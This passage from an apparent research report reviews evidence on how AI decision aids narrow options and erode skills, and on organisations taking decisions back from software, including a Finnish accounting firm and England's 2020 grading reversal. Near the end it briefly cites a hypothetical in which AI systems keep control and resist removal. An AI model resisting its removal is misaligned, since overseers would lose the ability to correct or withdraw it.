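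People can also stop considering an option that is still available. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies that tested this with 1,305 participants. In the main task, box A held one dollar and box B held either three dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that box B held three dollars only if the AI had predicted they would take box B alone.

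The contents of the boxes were fixed, so taking both always paid a dollar more than taking only box B. In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the dollar when the contents were attributed to an AI prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, the figures were 42–45% and about 15%. Across both studies, belief in an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. Giving it up reduced average earnings by 10.7% if box B was full and four dollars were available, and by 42.9% if box B was empty and only one dollar was available.

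Philosophers have long disputed whether these people made a mistake, in a problem known as Newcomb's paradox. If the predictor were accurate, people who took only box B would usually leave with three dollars and the others with one. Naito and Shirado don't call the choice irrational. In their experiments, however, no system was making predictions, so these participants gave up money because of an ability they imagined the system had.

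A third study described everyday situations, including a job interview. Participants made the equivalent choice in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's. The human expert's prediction therefore had a stronger effect than the AI's.

These results concern individuals, but they suggest how predictions could narrow choices in organisations. For example, a manager might drop a proposal because software predicts that the board will reject it. The board would then never see the proposal, even though nobody had barred the manager from submitting it. A study of real proposals would be needed to show whether this happens.

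### Comparison with the previous filter

An employer that objects to software removing options would need people to examine them instead. Reading the 2,404 applications for an average pymetrics position at five minutes each would take about 200 hours, or five working weeks. Employers are unlikely to do that for every vacancy. The practical alternative is usually another filter, such as a keyword search or a recruiter who stops after the first hundred files.

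Résumé screening may be a worse filter than the AI interview. In the first experiment by Aka and colleagues, recruiters who saw the AI's report shortlisted people with lower résumé scores than other recruiters did, and more of those people passed. Résumé scores had apparently obscured some capable candidates. But the AI interview also narrowed the pool, because three quarters of those invited never completed it. Résumé quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, so it is hard to know what kind of candidates the employer lost.

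Human gatekeepers, such as BancaMia's loan officers, can be just as hard to check, but they usually differ from one another. One recruiter may like an applicant whom another dislikes, while a shared model assesses that applicant the same way at every employer that uses it. An automated filter could therefore improve each employer's shortlist and still leave some people with fewer chances overall. An employer that looks only at its own shortlists would see the improvement but not the lost chances.

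### Measuring what the deciders never see

An automated filter can be rerun on old cases, but a loan officer's past decisions cannot. The pymetrics models always gave the same output for the same data, so researchers could run past applicants' data through hundreds of them years later. An organisation that keeps its rejected options and the version of the model that rejected them can find out what a different setting would have let through.

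The simplest measure of narrowing is the share of options that no person sees. An organisation should base this on the files people actually open, not the files they could open. Micro1's recruiters could open every file, so the second method would have put their figure at zero. The organisation should also calculate the share separately for each kind of decision, because an overall figure can hide differences between them. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning level. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions one at a time, about one in ten fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

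Removing a high share of options before people choose isn't necessarily bad, since most of those options may be poor. To check whether they are, the organisation can return a random sample of them to the people who decide. For example, suppose an employer receives 2,400 applications, and its system recommends 1,400 and rejects 1,000. The employer could draw 100 applications at random from each group, remove the scores, mix the applications together and give them to recruiters.

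| | Recommended | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Sample | 100 | 100 |
| Recruiters would interview | 30 | 6 |
| Estimate for the whole pile | 420 | 60 |

Recruiters would have wanted to interview about 480 people, and the system hid 60 of them, or 12.5%. The exercise takes about 17 hours at five minutes a file. Its result is imprecise, because finding 6 in 100 is consistent with about 30 to 120 hidden candidates. Even if recruiters found nobody worth interviewing in the rejected sample, the full rejected pile could still contain up to 30 such candidates.

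The employer can then test the previous filter on the same applications. If a résumé score would also have rejected 1,000 applicants, and a sample of 100 of them includes 12 worth interviewing, compared with 6 in the new system's sample, the new system looks better. With samples this small, the difference could still be luck. If each sample had 400 people and the rates were still 12% and 6%, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

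An employer learns more by interviewing some of the rejected applicants and hiring the best than by finding out which ones its recruiters would have liked, because recruiters can be wrong. *Decision Traces* (2026), a paper on hiring data, summarises earlier research by Li and colleagues, which found that firms rely too much on familiar signals and miss good candidates of kinds they seldom try. A filter trained on current employees could make this worse, because the applicants it rejects never enter its training data as successful employees.

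When a system writes the options, there are no rejected ones to sample. People can instead list their own options before they see the system's. In the Knowledge at Wharton article, Meincke similarly suggests that teams start with human ideas and bring in AI afterwards. Members should write their lists separately, so that the first person to speak doesn't set the agenda for the others.

Suppose five managers list 12 ways to cut delivery times, and the system then suggests eight, of which five are already on their lists. The system has added three options and left out seven. If the managers had started with its list, they might never have considered those seven. Over a year, the organisation could record how often its final choice came only from the managers' lists, only from the system's, or from both. If the managers' lists get shorter or increasingly resemble the system's, they may be starting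 to think only of the options it usually offers. Or they may have consulted the same chatbot before writing their lists, in which case the two sets of options would not be independent.

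## Can people still decide well when the system is taken away?

A manager who is used to choosing from a system's list of options may find it hard to draw up a list alone. This matters most after a *withdrawal*, the removal of an automated system from decisions it made or supported. The people who used the system then have to decide without it, at least for a while. An organisation may plan a withdrawal, for example by ending a contract, or an outage or a regulator may force one.

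People usually decide less well as soon as the system is taken away because they have lost a useful aid, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the system damaged their abilities. To find out whether it did, a researcher has to compare how well they decide now with how well they would have decided if they had never used it.

### Three effects of withdrawal

People who have used a system can do worse than this for three reasons.

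- *Losing a skill.* They could once do the task unaided, but got worse at it because they stopped practising.
- *Never acquiring a skill.* They learned the job with the system and did not learn to do it without.
- *A temporary drop.* They still have the skill, but need time to return to old habits, such as checking every figure themselves.

Researchers often use the word *deskilling* both for losing a skill and for never acquiring it, but each effect needs its own comparison. To detect a lost skill, a researcher measures experienced people's unaided work before the system is introduced and after it is removed, and compares the change with that of similar people who never had the system. To detect a skill that people never acquired, the researcher compares the unaided work of beginners who trained with the system and beginners who trained without it. The researcher can tell that a drop is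 temporary only by continuing to measure after the system is removed.

For example, suppose a bank's new credit analysts judge 60% of test files correctly when they start. After a year, those who trained without a system judge 75% correctly, and those who trained with one judge 68% correctly when they work unaided. The second group has improved by eight percentage points, so comparing it with its own starting point would show no harm. But it is seven points behind where it would have been without the system.

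The bank's experienced analysts judged 80% of files correctly before the system arrived and 74% in the first week after it was withdrawn, while similar analysts at another branch stayed at 80% throughout. If the first group returns to 80% within two weeks, it probably never lost the skill, because beginners needed a year to gain 15 points. If recovery takes six months, the analysts probably had to relearn part of the job.

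### Puzzles with predictions that stopped

In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) tested whether beginners learn less when a system helps them. They recruited 291 people in Britain through an online platform and had each make 60 investment decisions, in 12 blocks of five. Participants chose between a safe asset that always paid two units and a risky one that paid four if the market was strong and nothing if it was weak.

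Four fictional experts gave opinions on the market, and their reliability followed a fixed pattern that participants could work out. In a good economy, for instance, the first expert was right 80% of the time and the second 50%, and in a bad economy these figures were reversed. Participants learned the state of the market after every decision, and the instructions told them that understanding the pattern would benefit them.

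In the first half, 149 of the participants also saw predictions, without explanations, from a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. The predictions stopped without warning halfway through. The other 142 participants never saw any.

| Share of decisions that were correct | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions in the first half only | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| No predictions | 60.2% | 65.1% |

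The first group's accuracy fell by 9.8 points after the withdrawal, mostly because people no longer had the predictions to help them. The 3.2-point gap between the groups in the second half is a better measure of how much the predictions had reduced learning, and it accounts for about a third of the fall. Nobody knew the pattern at the start, so the gap reflects a skill that people had failed to acquire rather than lost.

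People who had practised with predictions had still learned something. In their first block without predictions, they got 61.3% of decisions right, compared with 55.6% for complete beginners and 66.1% for people who had practised the same amount without predictions. They had therefore made about half as much progress as the group without predictions.

The gap was between four and five points in the first two blocks after the system was taken away. In the remaining four blocks it was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the participants caught up, but the evidence is weak. Participants' accuracy rose only from about 61% to 63% over the second half, with no significant trend, so the gap may have narrowed partly by chance.

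Over the whole experiment, people who had predictions got 66.8% of decisions right, compared with 62.7% for people who did not. Their accuracy was 11.5 percentage points higher while they had the predictions, but 3.2 points lower after the predictions were withdrawn. If that loss had never faded, they would have had to make about 3.6 times as many decisions without the predictions as with them to cancel the benefit. This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, which may not be true if a system is most likely to fail in a crisis.

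Bauer and colleagues also examined whether people who blindly trusted the predictions learned less. They could not assign trust at random, so they compared people whose first prediction happened to be wrong (12.1% of those with predictions, or about 18 people) with the rest of those who had predictions. The people whose first prediction was wrong went on to overrule 25.9% of predictions, compared with 20.4% for the rest. After the predictions were withdrawn, they got 65.4% of decisions right, about the same as people who had never had predictions, while the rest got 61.4%.

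This is weak evidence because the difference misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and depends on about 18 people. The test also appears to treat each person's 30 decisions as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Showing new users some of a system's mistakes would be easy to try, but one small comparison can't establish that it protects their skills.

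A trial also found that programmers learned less when they had help from AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Those who had used it did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need if the assistant were unavailable or wrong.

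### Giving up sooner

People may also do worse when a system is taken away because they try less hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States.

In the first experiment, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on right ones, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had chosen not to try.

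The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections. The third used reading comprehension questions, five with the AI and three without. The table gives the results for the last three problems, after the AI was removed.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
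| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. In the group without AI, this removed people who couldn't do fractions, but similar people in the other group could pass by copying answers. The rule excluded 26% of the group without AI and 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment, the researchers selected people by a short test before anyone had the AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance, although it was significant again in the reading experiment.

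Adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, so these results are unlikely to reflect a lost skill. Some of the gap may come from missed practice, because people without the AI had just worked through all the earlier problems themselves. The rest would be a change in effort. Liu and colleagues suggest this could happen because people who get answers in seconds start to feel that ordinary work takes too long, and because people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. The researchers tested everyone straight after removing the AI, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts for months or wears off within the hour.

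In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked how people had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the AI. These results are not enough to conclude that asking for answers does harm that asking for hints avoids.

But participants chose how to use the AI. The remaining 12%, who reported not using it, solved 89% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than the group that never had it. Neither group got help, so the AI can hardly explain the difference. The people who declined help were probably more able or more determined, in ways that did not show up in the three easy problems at the start. Those who asked for hints could also have been more able or more determined.

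### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known evidence on whether experienced professionals lose their skills comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors' *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the following three months, they found an adenoma in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had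 performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scientific American, so they had already acquired the skill.

This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never had AI. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the fall, and the review mentions trends over time, the season and the mix of patients. The mix is a particular concern because the centres used AI for only some examinations. If they examined more of their high-risk patients with AI, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. Detection was still lower after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

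Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect. He also worked on a Norwegian trial that did not find it. The trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. This measure includes adenomas and another kind of growth, serrated polyps, but excludes adenomas under five millimetres.

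| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For both groups, the difference between the first and last phases was small enough to be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during the weeks when they did worse without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the harm may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result was a temporary change in habits. A doctor used to the software marking growths may search the screen less actively on days without it.

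The Norwegian trial may also have been too small to detect a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. Starting from a detection rate of 28.3%, that means a new rate anywhere between about 23% and about 31%. The Polish interval runs from 11% to 47% lower odds. A fall in the odds of between 11% and 24% would fit both studies, though they counted different growths.

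The Norwegian trial could have missed an effect for other reasons too. It had no comparison group either, and the less experienced doctors' last-phase examinations came on average 17 months after their first-phase ones. They should have improved in that time, which could hide a loss. Three of them carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also reports only one average for that whole phase, so a drop in the first few weeks might not be visible.

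Pedersen and colleagues mention a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unassisted detection did not decline over the three years after AI was introduced. The doctors who were best at finding adenomas even improved faster. This is evidence against the idea that experienced doctors always get worse while using AI, but the long period again makes it hard to separate the software's effect from that of ordinary experience.

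### Customer support during outages

Some workers seem to have become better at their job by using AI, and to have kept some of that improvement when the AI failed. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose firm introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and the agents decided what to send. It raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. Agents who had the assistant from their first day solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that others took eight to ten months to reach.

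These gains could have come from learning or from copying the suggestions. To tell which, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at software outages, when the assistant stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. During large outages, agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats an estimated 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. The improvement was small if the outage came a month after an agent started using the assistant, and clearer after three months.

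Only agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start became faster during outages. Those who often ignored the suggestions did not improve, even after months with the assistant. Both groups had gained experience in the meantime, so experience alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The estimates are uncertain because large outages were rare. The reduction in chat time was also greater during outages than the 10% to 15% seen while the assistant was working. Agents are unlikely to have benefited more from the assistant when it was off, so the customers who wrote in during outages may have had simpler problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long these chats lasted, so they don't know whether the agents solved as many problems.

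Outages are also too short for skills to fade much. An agent might remember a useful phrase the next day but forget it within six months. The study is therefore better evidence that people can learn from an assistant than that they would cope with losing it permanently.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because of privacy concerns, then lifted the ban in late April. Economists could use this sudden withdrawal to study programmers, because GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps public records of its users' daily activity.

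Two versions of the same research on Italy's ChatGPT ban report very different effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries, and reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

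Their revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced the earlier one and used data on more than 36,000 people. It found no systematic change in experienced programmers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely than before to produce something on each of the first two business days, and the quality of their work rose. The effect shrank over the following days. One explanation Kreitmeir and Raschky offer is that beginners had been losing time on wrong answers from ChatGPT that they couldn't easily recognise.

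Other researchers compared 88,022 open-source developers in Italy, France and Portugal and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. This implies that Italy's ban modestly lowered productivity, so it is still unclear whether the ban helped or hurt programmers.

The two-day recovery in the first version is a poor guide to how quickly people adapt, because the second version found no general fall in output to recover from. Programmers could also get round the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and there are signs that Italians soon did. Other AI tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant, remained available. A return to normal output could therefore mean that people had managed without AI or that they had found another way to use it.

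Because of the Easter holiday, the revised paper covers only four working days before the ban and four after. It mostly records whether a person did anything of a given kind on a given day, which can show whether work stopped but gives little evidence of how well people made decisions.

### What could explain the different results

One difference between the studies is what a person could reuse from the system. A support agent who sends a suggested question sees how the customer responds and can ask the same question next time. A prediction that the market is strong helps with one decision but doesn't show how to weigh the four experts. This may be why support agents who followed the system closely learned more, while participants who did so in the experiment by Bauer and colleagues learned, if anything, less.

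*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials at a university, contrasts the support assistant with GPT-4 as students used it in an experiment by Bastani and colleagues. The assistant had learned from successful agents' conversations and passed on their practices to beginners. The students had unrestricted access to GPT-4, so they could get answers without working through the problems, and they learned less. Liu and colleagues add that a version designed as a tutor reduced this harm. Because the experiment was randomised, it is better evidence for giving hints instead of answers than the choices people made in the fractions study.

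An explanation helps only if the person reads it. GPT-5 could have shown participants how to solve every fraction problem, but most mainly wanted the answer. Whether people learn from a system depends on their aims and deadlines as well as its design.

The effect of prior expertise is less clear. Beginners gained most in customer support, but learned less than they should have in the puzzle experiment. Experienced doctors did worse in Poland and about the same in Norway. The most skilled support agents gained little from the assistant, and the quality of their work fell slightly while they used it, perhaps because they accepted suggestions instead of writing something better. Experts have less to learn from a system and can lose more by following it, but using one may also prevent beginners from becoming experts.

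Feedback can't be the whole explanation either. Bauer and colleagues told participants the right answer after every decision, and those who were given predictions still learned less. Knowing that an answer was right teaches people little if they didn't work it out themselves. Feedback may be more important for keeping a skill than for learning one. A support agent soon notices an unhappy customer, but a doctor who misses a growth may not find out for years, if ever, and so has no signal that she is searching less thoroughly.

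The results do not depend in any simple way on how long people used the system, since harm appeared after a few minutes of work on fractions and learning after three months of customer support. But effort can change within minutes, while a well-practised skill may take years to fade. Scientific American reported on accountants who forgot routine tasks after more than a decade with an automated system. Regularly working without the system could slow this loss, much as pilots practise flying by hand.

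### How long recovery takes

Very few studies follow people for long after a system is withdrawn. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skills after using AI. The table shows how long people in the main studies used a system and how long researchers then observed them without it.

| Study | Use of the system | Observation without it |
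|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues | Half of a session of about 30 minutes | The other half |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 to 12 problems | 3 problems |
| Polish colonoscopies | Three months, for some examinations | The same three months, for other examinations |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 69 to 312 examinations per doctor | 14 to 260 examinations per doctor |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Mostly up to five months | Minutes to a few hours |
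| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Up to four months | Four working days |

Only the Norwegian trial followed professionals for months after they stopped using a system, and it did not report monthly results. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui that found lasting harm among undergraduates after coursework with AI, but students still learning a subject may not recover in the same way as professionals who once knew it well.

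The speed of recovery can matter more than the size of the initial drop. Suppose a clinic that does 100 colonoscopies a month loses its AI, and its doctors' detection rate starts six percentage points below what it would have been if they had never used the system, as in the Polish study. If that gap halves every month, they miss an adenoma in six extra patients in the first month, three in the second, and about 12 altogether. If the gap never closes, they miss one in 72 extra patients in the first year. A single test in the first week would give the same result in both cases.

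## Have organisations managed to return decisions to people?

Some organisations have taken decisions back from an automated system, but few have described in detail what happened next. The fullest account is of an accounting firm whose staff were still relearning one task about two years after the firm stopped using its software. Better-known reversals, such as England's return to teachers' grades in 2020, were much faster, mainly because the people who took over were still in place and knew the work.

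### An accounting firm that dropped its software

When a company buys a machine, it spreads the cost over several years. In Finland, the amount it deducts for tax in a given year can differ from the amount in its accounts, and an accountant has to track the difference. The tax rules offer little practical guidance, so people learn this work mainly by doing it.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm they call AccComp, which had nearly 1,000 employees and did accounting for other companies. In 2008 it introduced specialised software for fixed assets such as buildings, cars and machinery. An accountant entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The software then did the calculations, filled in a report that looked just like the tax office's form, and supplied answers to questions the tax office might ask.

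The accountants were legally responsible for these reports, so they kept the formal authority. But they usually submitted whatever the software produced, which gave it most of the real authority. A team leader recalled that if the software showed how to report something, "we would not start to question that".

In 2015 AccComp's management dropped the software because it wanted all functions on one central accounting system. The software had not made mistakes, and nobody was trying to give accountants more say. Management did not realise how much the specialised software did or how heavily the accountants relied on it. The new system had no specific functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in Excel. The employee responsible for keeping the others' knowledge of the rules up to date disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

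Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. The old software had automatically allocated the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, and nobody had done so since it was removed. One accountant said they "kind of didn't even know" this had to be done. AccComp hired consultants from the old software's maker, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports. Another accountant said AccComp would have faced sanctions without the correction.

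The accountants had asked for features in the new system before the change. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the requests had little effect, partly because management did not take them up and partly because the accountants could not say what they needed. The project left out the allocation function as a "luxury feature" because nobody recognised what it was for.

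### Two years of relearning

To work out what the software had been doing, the accountants looked up old client records in it and copied its report forms into Excel. They studied its manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote instructions for future cases. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent its accountants on outside courses. Management now required attendance, which had been optional for most accountants while the software was in use.

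By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give no date by which everyone could do the work well. They also had no measure of how skilled the accountants were before 2008. Some accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived, so they were learning parts of the job for the first time.

The firm did not regain everything. It had lost the employee who knew the rules best, and one accountant, who used to do mainly general accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked the change. Her manager valued the recovered knowledge but still thought automation was the way forward, because profit margins in outsourced accounting are thin and manual work takes a lot of time.

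In one respect the firm ended up with more human control than before. One person had held most of the knowledge, and the head of the unit now wanted team members to rely on each other, turning to the team leader only when nobody else could help. The accountants had not asked for this and pleaded for the automatic functions to return. Management at first refused because it thought people, not software, should have the expertise, but it later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again.

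The 2018 and 2023 papers almost certainly describe the same firm. Both call it AccComp, give it almost 1,000 employees and date the switch to 2015. In both, the follow-up interviews with two accountants and their manager last 55, 51 and 48 minutes. The papers differ on how long the firm had used the software (over a decade in the 2018 paper, seven years in the 2023 one) and use different pseudonyms for it. The two papers therefore amount to one case, to which the second adds further interviews, some from 2020.

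The evidence is mostly people's recollections. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Their accounts are consistent with one another and with the errors that clients and the tax office noticed, so it is hard to doubt that the firm had lost the ability to do the work. How quickly it lost that ability, and how much each accountant had forgotten, is much less certain.

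### From reliance to weaker checking

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a pattern adapted from the management writer Peter Senge, in which a quick remedy undermines a slower and better one. For example, a tired person who depends on coffee has less reason to fix their sleep. Accountants at AccComp had a tedious and difficult task, and they could lighten it slowly by becoming good at it or immediately by leaving it to the software.

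The loop then runs as follows:

1. The task is burdensome, so accountants rely on the software.
2. The software makes no visible mistakes, so they become complacent, which means they assume that all is well without looking.
3. They pay less attention to the task and check less.
4. Their skills fade, or never develop.
5. The task would now be harder to do by hand, so they have even more reason to rely on the software.

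Accountants came to check the software's work less carefully. They stopped following how it reached its figures, although it had a function that explained them. They also stopped keeping up with the law, and one recalled not paying attention during training sessions because the software would take care of any new rules. They stopped examining the reports as well. When the tax office asked a question, one accountant copied and pasted the software's answer.

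Managers became complacent through a similar loop. The software saved time and the firm performed better, so they saw no reason to insist on training or to test anyone's knowledge. This matters for returning decisions to people, because managers might otherwise have noticed that the accountants were losing their skills.

The explanation function may even have made things worse. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that accountants felt safe relying on the software without ever checking its reasoning, because they knew they could look it up whenever they needed to.

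The loop is a plausible reading of the interviews, but the researchers did not measure its parts or test it against another explanation. Time pressure could have produced much the same behaviour, since one accountant said she was too busy to find things out unless she had to. The loop also doesn't show that relying on the software was a mistake. The software did the job well for years and freed people for other work. The damage came when managers removed it without first finding out what it did and who else could do that work.

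### Reversals in public view

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to bring the grades into line with schools' past results. The model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Four days after the results came out, the government and Ofqual responded to protests by agreeing to give each pupil the teacher's grade, or the model's if that was higher.

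The reversal gave teachers real authority, because the model could no longer lower the grades they had submitted. It was also unusually easy, because teachers had submitted those grades two months earlier and didn't have to relearn anything or make a new decision. But outside examiners had marked most of the work before the pandemic, so the decision did not return to the people who used to make it. The reversal also didn't restore the old standard, as the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to almost two fifths.

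Two companies instead reversed decisions about staff. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it was cutting 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls. The staff's union disputed this and took the case to the national workplace tribunal. In August, before it had to replace anyone who had left, the bank apologised, admitted that it had not considered everything relevant, and told the 45 employees they could keep their jobs.

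The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant, which still handled most enquiries.

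*Automating Public Services* (2022), a survey by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Their reasons included doubts about whether the systems worked, legal challenges, and criticism from the press and campaigners. The count does not show how often decisions went back to people, because an agency that cancels a system may give the decision to caseworkers, buy another system, or stop making that kind of decision.

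### Rehiring people without returning decisions

We can learn little about who decides from the bank's reversal or Klarna's. Suppose a system refuses a customer's refund, and the customer asks to speak to a human agent. If the agent can only explain the refusal, the company has brought back a job without giving the agent any authority over the refund. If the agent can grant the refund alone, she is a decisive coalition of one for that case. If she can grant it only when the system also approves it, the minimal coalition is the agent and the system, and the system still has a veto.

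A company that rehired every agent it had dismissed could still choose any of these arrangements. England, by contrast, returned a decision to people without hiring anyone. Finding out whether a reversal restored authority would require comparing the cases staff could settle alone before automation with those they can settle alone now. Neither company's announcement gives enough information to make that comparison.

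AccComp shows that authority without skill isn't enough either. Once the software was gone, accountants had the formal right to decide and nobody to defer to, but they left out an essential step because they didn't know it existed.

### Obstacles to taking decisions back

Boudreaux described to RAND three obstacles to returning decisions to people in a hypothetical end state: the systems keep control, people have lost the skills they need, and removing the systems is costly. Ordinary organisations could also face these obstacles.

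In all of these cases, managers or public officials could switch the system off or overrule it whenever they chose. The only resistance came from people. AccComp's accountants wanted their software back, and the bank defended its job cuts until the union challenged them. An organisation may therefore find it hard to take decisions back long before any AI system can resist removal, because the people who benefit from the system want to keep it.

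The loss of skill was the main obstacle at AccComp, but it was not permanent. The firm could recover because it still had staff with some experience, old records to study, courses to attend and a supplier willing to sell its help. Some of these would be missing if a whole profession had automated the same task. AccComp also had to buy that help from the supplier whose product it had just abandoned. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that this kind of dependence gives a supplier bargaining power over customers who have lost their skills.

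The cost of removing software is easy to misjudge. AccComp switched off its software without difficulty, and intended the change to simplify its IT. The expense came afterwards, because the software had been doing work that nobody had listed.

An organisation is in *lock-in* when such costs are more than it can or will pay. AccComp was not locked in, since it did return the work to people, but it might have been if management had known the costs beforehand.

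### A model in which decisions never return

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, reach a stronger conclusion with a mathematical model. An organisation gives each task to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, after adding an allowance for risk. Let $C_H$ and $C_A$ be the costs of a person and an AI system, $R_H$ and $R_A$ their risks, and $\lambda$ how much the organisation cares about risk. The system gets the task if

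$$C_A+\lambda R_A < C_H+\lambda R_H.$$

For an AI system, risk includes errors, legal exposure and damage to the organisation's reputation. Suppose a person costs 50 a month and has a risk of 5, the system costs 20 and has a risk of 15, and $\lambda$ is 2. The person's total is 50 + 2 × 5 = 60 and the system's is 20 + 2 × 15 = 50. The system gets the whole task, because the basic model includes no benefit from sharing it. A small fall in the system's cost can therefore shift a whole task from a person to the system.

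Now suppose that the system's total can only stay the same or fall, while the person's stays at 60. The system will be cheaper in every later month too, so the organisation never has a reason to give the task back. Banerjee and Singh call this the irreversibility of automation. In this form it follows almost directly from the assumptions, which hold several things fixed:

- people's costs and risks do not change;
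- the organisation's constraints, such as legal requirements, do not change;
- the AI system's cost, including risk, never rises;
- switching between the two costs next to nothing.

Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that irreversibility "is not absolute" and that new regulation, greater AI risk or better-trained staff could reverse the result. Their later summary omits these conditions and calls the transformation "directional and irreversible", which is more than they prove. Their model describes what an organisation should do to minimise its costs and does not predict what organisations will do.

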